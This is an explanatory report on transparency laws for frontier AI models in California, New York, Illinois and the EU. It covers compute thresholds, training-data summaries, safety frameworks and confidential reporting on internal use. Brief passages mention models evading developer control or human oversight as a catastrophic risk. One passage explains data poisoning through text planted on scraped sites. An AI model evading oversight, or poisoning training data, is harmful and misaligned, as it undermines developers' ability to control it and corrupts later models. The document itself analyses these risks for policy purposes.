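# Transparency Obligations for AI Companies and Legal Guardrails for Frontier Models

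## What transparency laws for frontier AI are and whom they cover

Transparency laws for frontier AI require developers of the most capable AI models to disclose how they train and test those models, how they manage severe risks, and what safety incidents occur. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted such laws since 2024. The laws cover large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and define them mainly by the amount of computation used in training, usually measured in FLOPs (individual arithmetic operations). Only a handful of companies train models large enough to face the heaviest duties.

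The laws respond to a gap in information. A developer knows what data went into a model, what its own testers found, how its staff use unreleased versions, and how well it guards the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts). Officials and the public learn most of this only if the company chooses to publish it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) illustrated the gap with the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigation and 15% for effects after release. Developers supplied the underlying reports themselves, so the index is a better measure of their willingness to disclose than of their accuracy.

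The missing information would help governments buy AI systems, write rules for them, and decide where to send a small enforcement staff. But developers can disclose only what they know, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers on their own do not fully understand what they have built. Disclosure therefore needs to be paired with outside testing.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California might put its law into practice, describes an evidence dilemma in setting rules on how to build a safe model: writing them early may entrench the wrong practices, but waiting may leave people exposed. Starting with a duty to disclose commits the state to little and yields evidence for the next law. This argument holds only if the people who receive the disclosures read them and can act on them.

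Companies can disclose information to the public, a regulator or an outside verifier. Bommasani and colleagues often favour public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice harm before governments do. Publication is poorly suited to trade secrets or the details of unfixed weaknesses, but a regulator can receive these in confidence if it can keep them safe. A verifier, such as an auditor, reads what the company redacted from the published version and checks whether the company's claims hold. California's law requires companies to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. Illinois also requires an annual audit.

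A duty to disclose differs from a guardrail, which limits what a company may build or release. Politicians use "guardrail" more loosely, as when the governor's office promised "commonsense guardrails" in its announcement of California's law, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. However, a large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, so a promise there to hold back a certain kind of model becomes legally binding, though the developer can later rewrite it. The EU's AI Act goes further and requires providers of the most capable models to reduce risks as well as describe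 them.

### From voluntary commitments to law

Much of what these laws contain began as voluntary commitments. In 2023 the Biden administration and the G7 countries secured commitments from AI companies to publish reports on their models, and companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which American legislators still use although the order is no longer in force.

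In 2024, California's legislature tried to replace AI companies' promises with legal duties by passing SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that combined disclosure with direct limits on models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. One of his objections, relevant to every law discussed here, was that a test covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He asked instead for an approach based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts, and convened a working group to supply one.

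The group published a draft of its work, the California Report, in March 2025, received more than 60 sets of comments, and issued the final version on 17 June. The report endorses no bill. Its approach, "trust but verify", relies on developers to design and describe their own safety practices, since they hold most of the expertise, and has other people check their claims. The recommended checks include legal protection for whistleblowers and for independent researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harmful events after release. The report treats transparency as a means to other ends and takes seriously the charge of "transparency washing", meaning disclosure that changes nothing. In response, it recommends publishing widely and planning in advance how officials will use what they learn. Some commenters doubted that the checking could work yet, because evaluators lack agreed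 standards and often lack access to the models.

Senator Scott Wiener took up the recommendations within weeks. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented the amended SB 53 as a way to write the companies' voluntary commitments into law, so that all of them would compete on the same terms. Opponents then won several changes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and an increase in the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

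SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It protects whistleblowers, forbids materially false statements and makes developers report serious incidents, but no outsider has to examine a company's claims before or after it makes them. The three scholars who led the working group welcomed the law in measured terms, saying it "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

The EU imposes similar duties through its AI Act, enacted in June 2024. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce them since August 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, rejects the idea that American states simply copied the EU. The same few companies, academics and campaign groups took part in both processes. For example, Rishi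 Bommasani was a lead writer of the California Report and also helped chair a working group on the EU's Code of Practice, which providers may follow to show compliance.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one based largely on California's law, as shown by the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three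 states have in effect set a national standard, because developers release the same models across the country.

### Who is covered, and from when

All three American laws use the same two numbers. The EU's are lower, and revenue plays no part in them.

| Law | Models covered | Test for the heavier duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 training operations | Developer's revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | 1 January 2026 |
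| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 10^26 training operations | Developer's revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | More than 10^26 training operations | Developer's revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| AI Act (European Union) | From 10^23 training operations, as a guideline | Systemic risk: presumed above 10^25 operations, or designated by the EU AI Office | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |

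Under the American laws, a company is a frontier developer if it trains a model with enough computation, and a large frontier developer if its revenue is also high enough. Revenue includes that of affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a big corporation counts as large. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, with the release date, intended uses and contact details. It must report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

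New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities doing academic research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California's law does not expressly include either limit.

Europe's lower thresholds cover many more models. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Companies seldom publish the figure, so the count of three, which includes no models from Anthropic or Google, is better read as a minimum. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

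Under the statute's definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count of operations includes those used in the first training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the rule almost word for word, and New York's amended law has an equivalent.

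Coverage also depends on who uses the computation. California defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount, so a start-up that lightly adapts another company's open model does not become a frontier developer, even if training that model took far more than that amount. Because the definition includes intent, a company can fall under the law as soon as it begins a training run, long before it has a model to release. The EU puts light transparency duties on those who fine-tune other companies' models.

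### A worked example

Engineers estimate training computation with a simple formula:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. To process a token, the model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for these only the active parameters go into the formula.

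Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and about one eighth of the American threshold. Training a model with 300 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^26 operations, which is above every threshold in the table.

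If the developer of the second model stops at 55 trillion tokens, the total falls to 9.9 × 10^25 and the model drops out of all three American laws. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports the worry that this "regulatory cliff" will tempt companies to stay just below the threshold. Shortening the run by 8% would probably reduce the model's ability only slightly. But staying below the threshold is hard, because reinforcement learning worth 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the original run, would raise the total to 1.01 × 10^26 and bring the model back under the law. A company that wants its next model to be much larger would have to cross the threshold anyway.

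### Where the thresholds miss

The strongest reason for counting operations is that a developer can estimate the number before training starts and prepare to comply. Tests of dangerous abilities or counts of users would track risk more closely, but test results aren't available until the model exists, and user numbers aren't available until after release. Bommasani and colleagues accept this but conclude that computation should not be the only test. They argue that it is at best a simple first filter for models that deserve a closer look. The filter misses several kinds of model.

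Distilled models are one gap in the compute thresholds. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Training a student with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations, below even the EU's presumption threshold, yet the student may inherit much of what the teacher can do. The American definitions count the operations used to train the student but don't mention those used to train the teacher or produce its answers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes an earlier version of the act as resting on 10^26 operations plus $100 million in computing costs. That version also covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train, but the final text omits them. CSIS defends the omission by arguing that a clause about distillation would miss small, powerful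 models that other techniques may produce. That is a fair criticism of the clause, but it leaves the gap open. A large developer is still covered because of its other models, but it may not need a transparency report for its distilled model, and California only encourages it to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

The legal total excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions, because that isn't training. Many recent models solve harder problems when they compute for longer before answering, but these laws treat a model that gets a minute for each problem as the same size as the same model with a day for each. Reinforcement learning after the initial training run does count, so the laws account for only one of the two ways developers now improve a finished model.

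In California, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, and access for outside evaluators does not count. A company that uses a powerful model only for its own research therefore does not have to publish a transparency report on it. But training the model is enough to make the company a frontier developer. A large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, though an earlier draft of the law would have made the assessments public.

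A laboratory could raise billions from investors, train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and sell nothing. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have no duty to publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a fast-growing company also doesn't count as large until some months after it passes $500 million. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against tests based on the general size of a business and pointed to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models had a large influence. California's legislators still chose a revenue threshold, to spare smaller firms the burden, but acknowledged in the statute's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

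### How the thresholds can change

The EU can correct for gaps in its compute threshold the fastest, because its AI Office can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, which triggers the heavier duties. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the office may consider, including the number of parameters, the size of the data set, results on tests of ability, and market reach, which can be measured partly by whether the model has 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the office to a risky model that falls below the threshold. A distilled model with dangerous abilities could come under the Act this way, but no American regulator has a comparable power to designate a single model.

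A draft of California's SB 53 would have allowed faster updates by letting the attorney general adjust by regulation who counted as a covered developer, but legislators removed that power in the last round of amendments. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature, which would have to pass a new statute to adopt them. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before it begins training, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria closely follow the California Report, and they favour definitions based on computation over ones based on tests of a model's abilities, which would track danger better.

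In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules and can add reporting or publication requirements, although Morrison Foerster does not describe any power to change the thresholds. The Illinois General Assembly gave the state's emergency management agency an advisory role like that of California's department, with the first report due by 1 January 2029.

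## Disclosure of training data and computing power

Whether these laws cover a developer depends largely on how much computing power it uses for training, but neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish that figure. In the EU, developers record it in a confidential file and publish a summary of their training data. SB 53 does not require disclosure of training data, which California covers in an older statute, AB 2013. That statute applies to far more companies but does not require them to disclose computing power.

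### The four duties in Article 53

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of the AI Act's main disclosure rule. Every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that puts one on the EU market, must:

- write technical documentation and supply it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
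- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation, which include the model's architecture, its data, the computation used to train it and the energy consumed. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a form that signatories can use. Developers use it to describe how they trained the model (400 words recommended) and why they made their main design choices (200 words recommended). Only officials receive these descriptions and the energy figure, in megawatt-hours. Developers without a measurement may estimate energy use from the computation.

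A provider must notify the Commission when its model crosses the systemic-risk threshold, but otherwise it has to give officials the contents of this file only on request. For each item, the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and ask only for what it strictly needs. It will therefore tend to see the details only after it has found a reason to ask for them.

The regulator can check a declared computation figure in two ways, according to the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission. One starts from the number of parameters, as in the formula given earlier. The other starts from the hardware:

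operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

A training run on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and working at 40% of that peak for 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds), takes about 6.9 × 10^25 operations. If the parameter method gives a very different total, one of the two calculations contains an error or omits something. Article 53 lets the Commission prescribe a common method for measuring computing power, which would make different companies' figures comparable.

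artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists information for companies that build products on someone else's model, including the model's intended tasks, its licence, the formats it accepts, its number of parameters, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. The Code's form gives these companies only a range for the number of parameters, such as 100 to 500 billion, and reserves the exact figure for the AI Office. Signatories must normally answer further requests from these companies within 14 days.

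EU law lets companies mine text and data that they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. The provider's copyright policy must cover how it finds and complies with these reservations. Article 53 doesn't oblige the provider to publish the policy.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if their licence allows anyone to use, modify and share them and if the developer has published the weights, the architecture and information on use. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. Open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. This makes sense because a list of training documents cannot be extracted from a model's weights.

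### The public summary, field by field

Providers must write the summary using the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025).

| Part of the template | What the provider enters |
|---|---|
| Provider and model (1.1, 1.2) | Contact details, exact model versions, any existing model it modified, date of release in the EU |
| Size and type of data (1.3) | For text, one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more. Similar bands for images, audio and video. Kinds of content, languages, latest collection date |
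| Public datasets (2.1) | Name and link for each large dataset (over 3% of the public data used in that medium), and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data (2.2.1) | Yes or no, and the medium |
| Other private datasets (2.2.2) | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped data (2.3) | Names, purposes and behaviour of crawlers (programs that collect web pages), collection period, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
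| User data (2.4) | Whether the provider trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data (2.5) | Names of the released AI models that generated it, and a description of any unreleased ones |
| Other sources (2.6) | A narrative description, for example of digitised books or human feedback |
| Copyright opt-outs (3.1) | Measures to respect them, and whether the provider has signed the Code |
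| Illegal content (3.2) | A general account of measures to avoid or remove it |
| Other processing (3.3) | Anything the provider wishes to add |

The synthetic-data field partly fills a gap in the compute thresholds, because a company that distils a small model from a larger one has to identify or describe the larger one. Smaller companies have to list only the top 5% of the domains they scraped or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

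The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the least detail about licensed data, on the ground that the rights holders are parties to the deal and already know about it. That is true of a publisher, but a journalist whose publisher licensed its archive learns from the summary only that the provider has licensed some text, not from whom.

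A reader also can't work out how much computation the training used. The upper limit of the middle size band for text is 10,000 times the lower limit, and the form has no field for the number of parameters. The reported size describes the data before training, so it doesn't reflect how many times the developer trained the model on the same text.

A provider must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market, on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If it trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For models released before 2 August 2025, the deadline is 2 August 2027. Providers of these models may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover, provided they explain the gaps. All three models that CSIS counted above 10^26 operations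 came out before August 2025, so the later deadline applies to them.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 became law in September 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any generative AI system released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, free or paid. It has no threshold for computation or revenue and no exemption for open-source models, so a start-up that substantially modifies another company's model can fall under it. The law defines "training" to include testing, validation and fine-tuning. It exempts systems built solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

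The text in CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024) requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, covering twelve items:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
3. the number of data points, which may be a range;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the data;
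7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why;
10. the period of collection;
11. the dates on which the developer first used them;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), legislators wanted consumers to be able to compare competing systems. The list is poorly suited to that aim because half of its items begin with "whether", and nearly every developer that trains on the open web will have to answer yes on copyright and personal information. The first item could reveal more, but the statute doesn't define "high-level", so one developer may name each website while another writes "publicly available internet data".

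Some developers may also be unable to describe their training data accurately. Britain's data protection regulator spent two years examining leading developers and found that many do not sufficiently understand whether their datasets contain personal data, according to the National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*.

### A worked example: forum posts and Claude

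In 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the EU summaries, and its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) compares Reddit's allegation with what Anthropic published. The owner of a similar forum might read Anthropic's summaries to find out whether Claude was trained on its posts.

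Anthropic publishes separate summaries for models in the same family, while Google covers whole families in one document. The owner can therefore at least tell which model each of Anthropic's summaries describes and when that model went on sale. The collection date is less useful. The lab quotes Anthropic as saying that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, so the rest may have been collected later.

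The list of scraped domains is the field that matters most to the owner, but the lab found no domains in Anthropic's summary. No other provider had listed the sites it crawled either, although the template expressly requires it.

Even a complete list would only partly answer the owner's question. If the forum were listed, the owner would know that Anthropic had trained on its content, but not on which posts or how many. If it weren't, the forum might have fallen just below the top 10%. Its posts might also have come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, which providers report as a public dataset without listing the domains inside it. The owner could search the archive, but its operators regularly issue new versions, and the lab found that most providers don't state which one they used. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a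 particular site, but this is voluntary.

### How many providers have published summaries

For most of the first year, hardly any developers had published a summary of their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) noted in December that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data with their new models. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found five summaries by 12 January 2026. Their scoring system uses 242 measures to give each summary one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether readers can find it and understand it well enough to act). Four of the five summaries passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss AI Initiative's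 Apertus, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed.

By 7 August 2026, days after the EU's enforcement powers began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and judged that 20 more were missing. Most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Mistral had not named its crawler, so website owners could not block it. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters against illegal content. In its summary for Grok, xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

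On 29 August the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Accountability Lab's running count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and 46 models still lack one. In early August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but the later list includes DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. The requests may have contributed to the increase, though companies were already publishing faster as enforcement approached.

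Small open developers such as the French company Pleias still have the top grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+. The count of 80 out of 126 models doesn't measure compliance, because the 80 include several Phi models from 2023 whose summaries aren't due until 2027, and the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. One summary may also legally cover several models. OpenAI has published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could be lawful if the two share their training data.

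### The dispute over detail

Rights holders want to know whether a developer used a particular book, song or article, because a claim for payment usually starts with that information. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort et al., 2026) adds that privacy regulators need to know whether developers train on sensitive data, and that researchers struggle to understand what goes into the models. The Commission did not require details of individual works, reasoning that they would exceed the "summary" the Act calls for. The AI Office won't check individual works either. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, by the lawyers Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), describes the result as transparency in aggregate.

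Developers reply that their choice of data is a trade secret. Competitors can buy the same chips and read the same research, so a company's advantage may lie in which sources it uses, in what proportions, and how it filters them. The Commission largely accepted this argument and does not require developers to disclose the exact mix.

The trade-secret argument is much weaker for the names of public datasets, which anyone can download, and for the largest websites, which any competitor would scrape anyway. xAI makes the argument against the whole of AB 2013, which it is challenging in court. According to the wiki article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, commentators at the Institute for Law & AI answer that OpenAI and Anthropic complied, which suggests that a developer can satisfy the law without revealing anything sensitive. But the companies' compliance may show only that a vague statement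 is enough.

Developers also have a legal reason for secrecy, since a list of scraped websites would show who might sue them. Blankvoort and colleagues think that developers became more secretive partly to avoid liability. Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement* reports that companies have publicly cited technical complexity and an inability to trace every source. Those difficulties might excuse gaps in old datasets, but a crawler needs the address of every page it fetches, so ranking the domains should not be hard. The high grades of small open developers also suggest that the work is manageable, though they don't refute the trade-secret argument, because those developers have chosen to give their methods away.

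Security is a more limited objection to disclosure. Someone who knows which sites a developer scrapes could plant text there to corrupt the next model, which is known as data poisoning. This is a reason to withhold the filtering rules and perhaps the names of smaller sites, but an attacker can already guess the largest ones. Disclosing the list only to the regulator, in confidence, would avoid most of the risk, but it would not help a rights holder who needs the information to sue.

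### Why a summary reveals little about dangerous capabilities

The template is organised by source, which suits copyright owners better than people worried about biological weapons, who need to know what the model can do. A model's capabilities depend on small amounts of specialised data as well as on training methods and computation. For example, ten thousand virology papers of 10,000 tokens each total 10^8 tokens, or 0.001% of a training set of 10 trillion. In most models, a collection that size would fall far below the 3% threshold for a large dataset, and the site that hosts it might not be in the top 10% of domains.

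The field on filtering doesn't help either, because it covers only content that is illegal under EU law, and the European Commission expressly excludes the selection of data to raise a model's capability. Virology papers are legal, so a developer doesn't have to mention removing them to make its model safer or adding more to make it better at biology. The confidential file contains more about training methods, but nobody could reliably predict what a model can do even from a full list of its training data, so someone has to test the model to find out.

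## Published safety frameworks and reports on safety tests

Legislators in California and New York left model testing to developers. A large frontier developer writes a safety framework, tests each new model against it, publishes a summary of the results when it releases the model, and revises the framework as methods improve. The state can penalise a developer that fails to follow its own framework. At least twelve developers have published frameworks since the Seoul summit of 2024, so the leading companies already had frameworks to build on.

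### What a framework must describe

A framework deals only with catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
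- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition does not cover a chatbot that worsens the mental health of thousands of users, one at a time, or a model that repeats information people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, requires a large developer to describe how it approaches ten matters:

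1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations based on the results;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
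6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. securing unreleased model weights against theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. running the internal governance that puts all this into practice;
10. managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The thresholds matter most because the mitigations depend on them. A developer that sets a high threshold may have to apply few safeguards until a model reaches it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is the company's first model at that level, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework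 then required safeguards even for use inside OpenAI, and before release OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers at first. Another company could set its threshold higher or lower, and SB 53 would hold it to that threshold.

The statute requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each matter, so it does not dictate the approach. A developer that hardly ever uses outside assessors could arguably comply by saying so. The sixth item also lets developers decide which modifications are substantial, and therefore how often they must report on a model that they keep changing.

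### Reporting the results when a model is released

A developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

| Every frontier developer reports | A large frontier developer also summarises |
|---|---|
| Its website and a way for people to contact it | Its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework |
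| The model's release date | The results of those assessments |
| The languages and types of output the model supports | The extent to which third-party evaluators took part |
| Intended uses | Other steps it took to follow the framework |
| General restrictions or conditions on use | |

The left-hand column contains nothing about safety tests, so a developer below the revenue threshold can release a frontier model without reporting any.

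Developers may put the required information in a longer document such as a system card, which is convenient for companies that already publish one. However, readers may then have to search a very long document for a few required facts. OpenAI also published Astra's opening overview separately, as *Safety overview* (2026).

SB 53 sets no schedule for correcting a transparency report after release. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in September 2026. It corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. It also added a warning about its alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within the limits people set, saying that seeing no failures in them does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A developer that knowingly left an error about catastrophic risk in place might violate the ban on false statements, but the ban would not cover an error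 in a health score.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

By default, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing, and it doesn't need the office's consent.

The duty covers "any assessment" of these risks. A developer that rarely assesses the risks will have little to summarise, although its framework must explain how it assesses them. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The statute expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. The state's annual public report on incidents need not cover the summaries, so the public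 may learn nothing about them, even in aggregate.

Some companies disclose more about internal use than they have to. OpenAI reported that it encrypts saved versions of Astra, monitors all work in which the model uses tools, and alerts people who can stop it. It held back wider internal use until the model had passed alignment tests and paused work that did not yet meet the new rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the company's review of models before internal deployment. Outsiders can use these accounts to compare practices, which they can't do with the confidential summaries.

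### False statements, redactions and revisions

No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not misstate whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

If a developer reports that its model cannot help anyone design a pathogen, and university researchers show a month later that it can, the developer has probably not broken the law as long as it ran sensible tests and reported them honestly. It probably has if its own testers had found the ability and it left that finding out of the report. The case would be harder to judge if the developer had relied on a test it had good reason to distrust, because it would have to show that its statement was reasonable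 as well as sincere.

Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An earlier risk report by Anthropic lists one appendix in its contents only as "[Appendix redacted]". In a document that SB 53 requires, the developer would also have to explain the redaction somewhere in the published version. But the statute does not require developers to send the unredacted text to the state, so officials don't automatically see what was removed.

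Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it can work under the new rules for up to a month before the public sees them. No official has to approve the change or the justification.

### Where New York's law differs

The New York State Legislature copied most of these provisions into the final RAISE Act, including the ten items, the contents of the transparency report and the redaction rules. Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describes the wording on frameworks as the same as California's, but New York's differs slightly by requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each item. No court has interpreted the phrase, because the act doesn't take effect until January 2027, but the wording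 should make a one-line answer harder to defend.

New York also keeps more control over the summaries of internal use. A developer needs the agreement of the new office in the Department of Financial Services to depart from the three-month schedule, and the office may share the summaries with other government bodies. The office's annual report can include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

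Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office every two years, naming their contacts and, if they are privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, regardless of how safe the model is.

### Europe's confidential Model Report

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets out a similar sequence of steps for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but the results go mainly to the AI Office. A provider that doesn't sign the Code must show in another way that it meets the AI Act's duties to evaluate its models and reduce systemic risks.

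Signatories begin by identifying risks, and must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include the last of these. Signatories must also look for other possible systemic risks, including threats to public health and fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each identified risk could come about.

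To analyse each risk, they then test the model and gather evidence that isn't specific to it, such as research papers and incident data. They use this evidence to work out how the harm might unfold and estimate how likely and severe it would be. They keep collecting evidence after release, because users often find abilities that testers missed.

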